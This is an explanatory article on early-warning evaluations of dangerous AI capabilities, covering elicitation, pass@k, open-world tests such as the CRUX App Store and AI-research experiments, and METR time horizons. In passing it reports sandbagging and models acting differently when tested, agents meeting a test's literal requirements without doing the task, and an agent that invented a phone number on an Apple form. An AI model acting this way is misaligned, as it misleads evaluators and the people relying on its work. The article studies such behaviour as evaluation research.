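# Early-warning evaluations: detecting dangerous AI capabilities before average benchmark scores show them

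## What an early-warning evaluation measures

An early-warning evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do at its best, so that evaluators learn of a dangerous ability before it becomes routine. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text and that can now also write software, operate a computer and work on one problem for hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists abilities that call for such testing, including psychological manipulation, the capacity to act without human control, and knowledge useful for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test for these abilities before a model is released.

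Most published test results are averages, such as the statement that a new model solved 60% of the tasks in a benchmark. An average predicts reasonably well how the model will usually perform on similar work, but it predicts much less well what a determined person could get the model to do with a large budget and a hundred tries.

### How a test works

A test starts with a task and a way to tell whether the model has done it. A common form in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", in which evaluators hide a short string of text on a computer with a security flaw, and the model succeeds if it finds the string.

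A language model on its own only reads and writes text, so evaluators put it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold from a joint exercise of public institutes in Singapore, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere. It gave the model a choice of tools and instructed it to think step by step, plan before each tool call and reflect on the previous call.

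Every turn of the loop costs money, so evaluators set a token budget, which limits the number of tokens (fragments of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that published tests typically allow about 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions, and about a million on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

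When the attempt ends, a scoring rule turns it into a number. Capture-the-flag tasks give one point or none. McFadyen and her co-authors also used a longer exercise, a simulated attack on a computer network, which gives partial credit for each of 32 steps. The number's meaning depends on the rule. In one part of the exercise that Seah and colleagues report, a model that received an order to commit fraud passed only if it refused outright, because the institutes wanted to measure safe behaviour. A model that committed the fraud without a mistake would fail, although a capability test would count the same run as a success.

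Evaluators then repeat the procedure over a benchmark, a standard collection of tasks, and report the average score, which is the share of tasks or runs that the system completes under fixed conditions. For capture the flag, McFadyen and colleagues used 71 tasks with five runs of each, so each model's score averages 355 attempts. A failed attempt counts as zero whether the model had no idea what to do or was one command away from the flag when its budget ran out.

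### What a system usually does, can do, and will soon do

A firm that wants a model to answer its customers' letters needs to know what the model usually does, which it can learn by averaging results over a few hundred typical letters. The people who guard a hospital's network need to know the most that an attacker could achieve with the model, because a single break-in may be enough to do damage.

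Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between average and best-case performance in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, and point out that low benchmark scores often reflect problems unrelated to the ability being tested. A model may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep automated programs off a website), a service limits the number of requests, or a button on a web page does not respond. Evaluators remove such obstacles when they want to know the best result a model can achieve, but leave them in place when they want the average, because repairing hundreds of runs by hand is impractical.

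Evaluators cannot directly observe what a system will soon be able to do, so they infer it from current test results. Kapoor and colleagues reason that an ability that now appears only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread. Google DeepMind uses the phrase "early warning evaluations" for tests of how close a model has come to a "critical capability level", a degree of ability that the company regards as dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the tests should flag when a model might reach that level before the next risk assessment. In both uses, the inference is only as reliable as the assumption about how quickly an ability seen only under favourable conditions will become common.

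### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts or further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists these techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several candidate answers and keeping the best, and having groups of model instances criticise each other's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It therefore also sees elicitation as a possible forecasting tool, because a model tested with strong elicitation today may resemble a later model in ordinary use.

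Evaluators have to judge how much effort to put into raising a model's score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says they should look for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), prompting or extra computing. It acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort remains an open question.

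The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the same model could do with better elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. When a later effort, Project Naptime, put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Anyone relying on the first result would have underestimated the danger because of how the model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues more generally that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation method is really a claim about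 a testing configuration.

Evaluators can't measure the full gap because nobody knows what the best possible elicitation would achieve. They can only compare a weaker method with a stronger one and conclude that the gap was at least as large as the difference between their results.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that breaks into a test network once has shown that it can do so under those conditions, even if every later attempt fails. But a failure has many possible explanations. The budget may have been too small, the prompt may have been unclear, a tool may have crashed, or the model may have declined the task because its developer trained it to. The model may even have underperformed during the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have observed this in experiments.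 *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it), so a failed performance need not mean that the competence is absent.

Any elicited result is therefore a lower bound on the model's best performance, which may be higher by an unknown amount. The Singapore Consensus applies the same reasoning to harmful behaviour and so warns that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

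A genuine success shows that a system can do a task, but it is little evidence that the system can do it reliably. A success is not genuine if the solution had leaked into the training data or if a human helper did the hard part. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it tried, and one lucky run out of fifty does not meet that standard. Kapoor and colleagues accept that where the chance of success is low, a single success is evidence that the task is feasible but not that a typical attempt would succeed. For a warning about danger, feasibility is often the relevant standard, because an attacker may be content with one success in fifty.

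A model's failure at a task is also evidence, and it is stronger evidence when evaluators have tried harder to get the model to succeed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, every model did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below the maximum number of tokens allowed. A failure well past that point is better evidence of a real limit than a failure at a tight token limit, at least for the scaffold in use. Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were consistently better than any attacker at drawing out its abilities, but they think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of this.

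### What repeated attempts add

Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of its runs. An evaluator who runs the task five times has roughly a 90% chance of seeing five failures. Even with far more runs, the task adds almost nothing to the average score, so a reader would conclude that the model cannot do it.

Now let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 - p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 - p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, which researchers write as pass@k, is therefore

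pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 87%. Thirty-five attempts are enough for slightly better than even odds of at least one success.

The measure comes from software testing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues introduced it, and a way to estimate it, in their paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. The evaluator runs the task n times, with n at least k, counts the c successes, and computes 1 - C(n - c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the share of all possible selections of k runs from the n that contain at least one success.

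The simple formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be. Suppose a model succeeds whenever a certain tool works and fails otherwise, and the tool works in 2% of sessions. A hundred attempts within one session then all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success stays at 2%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that when the order of attempts does not matter and the success rate varies between sessions or problems, pass@k is lower than the value the formula gives for the average rate. The formula can also give too low a value, because a model that learns its last answer was wrong and tries something different may have a better chance on later attempts than on its first.

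A more common mistake is to put a benchmark's average score into the formula as though it were the success rate on every task. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives an example. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, it will still solve only half after two attempts at each, but the formula with p = 1/2 gives three quarters. The error grows when successes are rare. Suppose a model averages 2% on a benchmark of 100 tasks and makes a hundred attempts at each. If it has a 2% chance on every task, it will solve about 87 of them at least once. If it always solves two tasks and never solves the others, it will still solve only two. The average score is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs the results for each task to distinguish them. In the logs that Bay and Yearick examined, attempts at the same problem were almost independent, so the variation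 in difficulty between problems looks like the larger practical concern.

One success in a hundred attempts is also of little use to someone who can't tell which one it was. Bay and Yearick stress that a rising pass@k yields usable answers only where a checker can identify the correct one, as a test suite does for code. An intruder usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone with a hundred different AI-written protocols for growing a pathogen has no comparably easy way to check them. This suggests that rare successes are a more immediate danger in cybersecurity than in biology.

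### Who needs the warning

Developers could act first. With some months' notice, they can build and test safeguards, protect the model's files against theft, restrict who may use the riskiest functions, or delay a release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was a sensible response, because such tests give a lower bound on what a model can do.

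Governments face what the same authors call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Major legislation typically takes years, so a few months' warning would seldom be enough to pass a new law. It would be enough to commission independent tests, or to press the operators of power grids and hospitals to adopt AI tools for their own defence.

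The people defending at-risk systems need the most specific notice. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review with almost no help, and they told Apple four weeks before publishing. An app store can use that time to prepare for a surge in machine-made submissions. Similar notice would give maintainers of vulnerable software time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools.

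Researchers disagree about where early warnings should come from. Kapoor and his co-authors favour best-case demonstrations, particularly open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, realistic task once or a few times, with humans helping it past incidental obstacles. Others track averages over many tasks and how these change over time. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Google DeepMind and other developers rely on preset alert thresholds, which they place below the dangerous level to leave a safety margin. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can guarantee a warning.

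## The case for testing the best a system can do

The argument for best-case testing assumes that what is possible only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread. Kapoor and colleagues do not prove this, but it is plausible, because once one team has worked out a setup, others can copy it for little money, and the next model may need less help.

An evaluator looking for the best case also needs fewer runs than one measuring an average, which requires a large sample. One genuine success is enough to show that an agent (a model acting through a scaffold) can do a task, so the evaluator can spend the money for hundreds of short attempts on a single long one. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, spent about $20,000 having agents based on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions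 for a computer. A few hundred such runs would cost several million dollars.

### Why benchmark scores can err in both directions

Benchmark tasks need exact specifications and answers that can be checked automatically. Developers look for the same properties in tasks for reinforcement learning, where a program rewards the model for correct results during training. A high score may therefore mean only that the developer trained the model on very similar tasks, even if the test questions never leaked. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading platform for running agent evaluations, is also a training platform. They add that some habits raise scores but do harm elsewhere. A model that always guesses will gain marks on a multiple-choice medical exam, but a doctor using it needs to know when the model is unsure.

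Benchmarks also leave out many of the difficulties of real work, such as vague instructions and unexpected replies. Audits of SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, found that the software's maintainers would have rejected many AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests.

Scores can also be too low, because of small budgets and incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Both kinds of error can affect the same benchmark, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell which is larger.

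Benchmarks are hard to repair. Many faults become apparent only when a stronger model finds an unforeseen shortcut. The developers then need months to release a corrected version, and they must rerun older models on it to keep results comparable over time. A team running a single long evaluation can find some faults in a rehearsal and fix others as they arise.

Testing the best a system can do guards better against underestimating its ability than against overestimating it, since an impressive demonstration can also overstate ability. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of a standard set of stress tests and compiled the Linux operating system, yet a user complained that it failed on "hello world", the short program that beginners write first. Enthusiasts and critics drew opposite conclusions from the same compiler. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the write-up, which did not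 specify whether the experiment tested working productively for two weeks or producing software fit for use. They recommend that evaluators define, before they begin, which ability they are testing and what a success would imply.

### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues place evaluations on a gradient with roughly five levels. Evaluators have moved along it as models neared the maximum score on simpler tests. Most of the simpler agent tests run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that the evaluators control.

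| Kind of test | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | MMLU and GPQA, sets of multiple-choice questions | People rarely use a model by asking it multiple-choice questions |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, a set of requests from real users | The exchanges are short |
| Agent tasks, outcome only | SWE-bench; WebArena, a set of tasks on websites | The score shows whether the agent finished, but not how |
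| Agent tasks with log analysis | METR's time-horizon tests | The tasks are fixed in advance and run in a sandbox |
| Open-world evaluation | Carlini's compiler | Other teams cannot easily reproduce the result |

Five criteria mark out the last level:

1. **Openness.** The agent works in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
2. **Complexity and duration.** A person would need days or weeks for the task, which has many interdependent steps.
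3. **Number of tasks.** There is one task, or a handful, so that evaluators can inspect each run closely.
4. **Human intervention.** People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
5. **Method of evaluation.** The evaluators rely mainly on a close reading of the agent's logs, and less on a single average.

No single criterion is decisive. The compiler project and an experiment in which Claude played the video game Pokémon Red both ran in a sandbox, but they still qualify as open-world evaluations because they meet most of the other criteria. How a task is graded can also change its level. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of long professional tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade it, but more often another model does the grading, which makes it work much like an ordinary benchmark.

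### Human help as a means of elicitation

The fourth criterion allows human help, which Kapoor and colleagues treat as a way to elicit an agent's abilities, because an agent that gets past an obstacle with help can show what else it can do. This criterion is the most unusual of them because in most tests such help counts as contamination.

One of the ten earlier evaluations in their survey suggests how much human help can matter. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed, submitting solutions that met the test's literal requirements without doing the task. With human guidance, one agent succeeded, and the transformer it trained could carry out multi-step computations that had not appeared in training.

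That guidance went well beyond solving CAPTCHAs, so the agent and an expert achieved the result together. The result is still relevant to a warning, because a person misusing a model can guide it too, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do unattended. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to record exactly when, why and how anyone stepped in.

### The first CRUX experiment: publishing an app

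The same researchers founded CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that regularly runs open-world evaluations. In the first one, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Other tests had already covered coding in depth, so the team was more interested in the publishing process. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy online, fill in compliance questionnaires, submit the app and answer any objections from Apple's reviewers.

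The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can operate a browser and run for days. It had a virtual Mac with nearly unlimited permissions, an email address, and accounts with Apple's developer program and GitHub, a site for storing and publishing code. The experiment would succeed if the app reached the store. The team also counted its own interventions, separating unavoidable ones from those that reflected a weakness of the agent.

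The team first did two dry runs and fixed several faults they exposed in the setup. Both runs stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Preparing the environment took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees.

In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

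People intervened five times, four of them for reasons outside the agent. A person had to approve sensitive dialogs such as two-factor authentication, because Apple blocks simulated clicks on them, and also had to log in to the developer account. OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart, and Apple's policy required the team to approve the final release. The fifth intervention was avoidable. The agent could no longer find the login details the team had given it and asked for help. After a team member suggested reusing the earlier details, the agent found a stored access key in a hidden folder and continued. Kapoor and colleagues call this a lapse in memory management rather than a gap in ability. That is fair for a test of whether the agent can handle the submission process, but keeping track of such details over ten days is itself an ability that long tasks require.

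When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent entered one reserved for fiction, although it had asked the team for help on another occasion. This error appeared only in the logs, and Apple approved the app anyway. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store page showed a badly formatted screenshot. A pass-or-fail score would not have recorded any of these faults.

The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app. The rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied, because the team had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed the checks to subagents (helper copies with less text to read) and kept shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

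Because of these figures, the team saw the result as a warning and gave Apple's product security staff four weeks' notice. A spammer would pay for the setup only once. At $25 each, a thousand further apps would cost about $25,000 in model fees, plus some cheaper checking, and a person would have to click to release each one.

Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection, which may be the hardest part of the process. But the result is probably below the best this model could have achieved, because the team left OpenClaw almost entirely in its default configuration to see what a typical user could expect. A more determined effort might have removed the one avoidable intervention.

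### Why the team told the agent about the test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless told the agent that they were evaluating it. They thought this was becoming impractical to hide from a capable model, partly because they publish their experiments online, where future agents may read about them. They also argued that the problem mainly affects tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Knowing about a test can lead a model to behave better than it otherwise would, but it doesn't give the model the ability to publish an app.

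The team could also tell the agent that it would count avoidable requests for help, but that the agent was free to hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs. Without this explanation, the agent might have got stuck rather than ask for any help, and the team would have underestimated its abilities.

The authors suspect that disclosure led the agent to invent the telephone number, because it knew that requests for help would count against it. Their main argument also applies only to successes. If an agent fails a test that it knows is a test, the evaluators cannot rule out that this knowledge affected its effort.

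### The second CRUX experiment: open-ended AI research

The project's second experiment produced a failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents could do AI research on their own. Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend on this ability, because it would let each generation of systems help to build the next. Existing tests mostly measure how well agents improve a preset metric, such as the speed of a training run, but a researcher also has to choose hypotheses and recognise when an approach has failed.

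The team devised a method it calls shadow evaluation. The researchers give an agent the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's own authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

The team used two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The question in one was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The question in the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 in model fees, further credit to rent processors, and internet access. It could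 also send its drafts to several AI reviewing tools.

People intervened three times here as well. They fixed a fault in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by a day to see the best the agents could do, and asked for a more readable rewrite. None of their guidance concerned the research questions.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty processor environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced typeset papers. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

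The research was poor. The original authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. In the persona run, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other run, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

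Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out why. The agents had little sense of what makes a result publishable. They answered criticism by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments, and they did not start over. They also misjudged their time and money and gradually lost track of their instructions. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but they kept polishing the same papers. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

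### What a failure under good conditions is worth

How much a failure proves depends on whether the evaluators can exclude other explanations for it.

Kirgis and colleagues have several reasons to think they found a real limit. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so they did not fail for lack of money. The reviewers complained about the choice of data and the reasoning, and more computing would not obviously have improved either. The team also repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. The new agent found a better source of real data but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

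However, the evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. An agent that stops early may only need to be told to continue. The evaluators of GPT-5.5 had to do this by hand on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models. For the repeat run, the team wrote software that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget to spare. That agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Money did become a constraint in that run, because the agent spent most of it testing hypotheses and left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

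Earlier pilot runs without the model's extended reasoning produced clearly worse papers, but the team could not use the highest reasoning level in its main runs because the agent often timed out in rehearsals. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research. And since no expert steered the research, the experiment did not measure what an agent and a good scientist could do together.

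The graders could also have been biased. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. The team published the reviews and much of the other material so that outsiders can check the verdict. The scores were so low that a modest bias would probably not have changed the verdict.

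The result shows only that, in mid-2026, two strong models with general-purpose scaffolds could not answer two open-ended research questions in about a week without an expert's guidance. This is not enough to rule out automated AI research, because two questions are a small sample and nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined measures, which agents already do well.

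The failure is more useful as a baseline because it shows which abilities were missing, so later evaluators know what to look for. New unpublished papers can supply fresh questions. In the companion essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team commits to repeating shadow evaluations regularly to measure how quickly agents overcome these limits. If a later agent starts to abandon bad ideas and return to good ones, that would be a warning even if its paper still wasn't good enough to be accepted.

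### Objections to a sample of one

Kapoor and colleagues argue that one success is enough to show that something is possible, which is their main answer to critics who might dismiss a single run as an anecdote. They accept that other teams could not repeat their experiment exactly. They see this as a necessary result of making the test realistic, since standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic. They publish the full logs of the App Store run so that others can at least check the analysis.

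That reply is sound, but it assumes that readers know how many attempts there were. Kirgis and colleagues criticise AI developers who could submit many machine-written papers to conferences and report only the accepted ones. The same selection could distort open-world evaluations, because most are reported only by the people who ran them. One success in thirty attempts still proves that the task is feasible, but readers who hear only about the success will greatly overestimate the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

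Human help makes it harder to tell how much of a result to credit to the system. Careful records reduce this problem but don't remove it, because somebody still has to decide which obstacles were incidental. Kapoor and colleagues concede that blaming the OpenClaw crash on infrastructure was a judgment call. But a sceptic can use their scheme to reclassify an intervention and see how the conclusion changes.

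Such evaluations also cannot rank models, because with one or two runs per agent, chance variation may be larger than any real difference between two agents. Comparing two models' capabilities still requires a benchmark.

An agent with internet access may also find a solution online instead of working it out. This makes it hard to tell general competence from a lucky search. It also makes comparisons over time unreliable, because the internet will contain more hints next year. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A spammer's agent can search the internet too, so a method it looks up for getting through Apple's forms is just as useful as one it works out. But a looked-up solution would invalidate a claim about original research, and shadow evaluations avoid this problem by using unpublished work.

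The log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so evaluators rely on other AI systems to search it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues caution in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that these tools can make mistakes and need evaluation themselves. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch the first and raise an alarm during the run. Such a monitor might have caught the invented telephone number before Apple received it.

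The most important practical objection is that one success is little evidence of how reliable a system is. Kapoor and colleagues propose reporting pass@k for a large k, or the success rate per dollar, where possible. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the success rate per dollar is p/c, and someone who keeps trying will spend an average of c/p dollars per success.

Suppose one agent succeeds in 10% of attempts at $25 each, and another in 80% of attempts at $400 each. An average score would rank the second agent higher, and a company that needs the job done properly the first time would choose it. But a spammer who loses only the $25 when an attempt fails would choose the first, because it costs $250 per success instead of $500. Twenty attempts with the first agent would cost $500 and give an 88% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

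These measures require repeated runs, which open-world evaluations were meant to avoid. At the original costs, twenty runs of the App Store experiment would cost about $20,000, and twenty compilers would cost $400,000. Neither CRUX experiment reports a pass@k. Evaluators could repeat only the cheap part of a task. For about $2,500, for example, an agent could build an app and prepare its submission a hundred times without sending anything to Apple. Where even that is too expensive, Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting partial progress and the money spent, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have brought the agent closer to finishing.

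## The case for averages and trends over many tasks

One successful App Store submission is evidence that an agent can publish an app, but it does little to show whether this year's models are far ahead of last year's, or when agents will manage a task ten times as long. To answer those questions, evaluators need to test models on many tasks under fixed conditions.

Another team can rerun a benchmark and check the score. Every model gets the same tasks, tools and budget, so the scores can be compared, and evaluators can estimate the likely error. If a model passes 60% of 228 tasks, and the tasks are a fair sample of their kind, its true pass rate is probably within about six points of 60%.

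Averages also protect against selective reporting, because the evaluators choose the tasks beforehand and count the failures. Suppose twenty teams each attempt a striking demonstration that has a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, and successful teams are the most likely to publish.

The biggest advantage of averages for early warning is that they can rise before any model has fully succeeded at a task. If the 32 steps of the simulated network attack were independent and equally hard, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish the attack in about 3% of runs, and one that got each step right 98% of the time would finish in 52%. An evaluator who counted only finished attacks would see almost nothing and then a sudden jump, while one who tracked the success rate per step would see a modest improvement and could project it forward. *Forecasting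 Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which apparent jumps in ability became smooth when the researchers changed the scoring rule.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known trend in AI evaluation is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. These people know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the code might do the same task much faster.

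METR then runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The result is a success rate for each task, which METR compares with the task's length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the next step as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. This means fitting an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

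p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program finds the values of h and b that best match the results. When t equals h, p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, for example, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

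The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish faster than people. It doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To estimate the error, METR draws many random samples from its tasks and test runs, refits the curve to each sample, and measures how much the resulting horizons vary. To find the trend, it plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that plot means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and extending the line gives a projected date for any chosen horizon.

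### METR's series and its doubling times

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that the doubling time had been about seven months since 2019 and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) released a second version of the measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

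| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

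METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that affected its measurements, so its January figures are slightly out of date, but the overall trend is similar. In January, METR reported doubling times of 196 days overall and 131 days since 2023. A chart that Poleg maintains from METR's results file, with 26 models up to April 2026, shows 188 days and 129 days.

For models since 2024 alone, METR's January figure for the doubling time was 89 days. The choice of period greatly affects forecasts. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

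Some of the apparent speed of progress comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's old set of 170 tasks, models' time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. The new set of 228 tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

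Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion in METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Without this assumption, Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new tasks, so part of the rapid growth since then took place in this easier range. This is a reason to be cautious about the 89-day figure in particular.

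In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

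### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A time horizon depends on one organisation's tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. This is difficult because few models have results on every benchmark. Hardly anyone tests a model from 2023 on the hardest problems of 2026, and the latest models would get nearly full marks on benchmarks from 2023.

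The index deals with this by a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It treats each score as the result of three unknown quantities:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(C - D)))

C is the model's general ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A program estimates all the values together by finding those that best fit the known scores. Because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, the index can compare an early model with a recent one even if they have no test in common. The index can also keep rising after scores on the older benchmarks have reached their ceiling.

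The unit has no natural meaning, because Epoch sets the scale by fixing the values of two reference models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. Nobody has a scale on which each point means the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the measure. This matters for warnings because a trend that is straight on one scale will be curved on another, and extending the two lines will give different dates.

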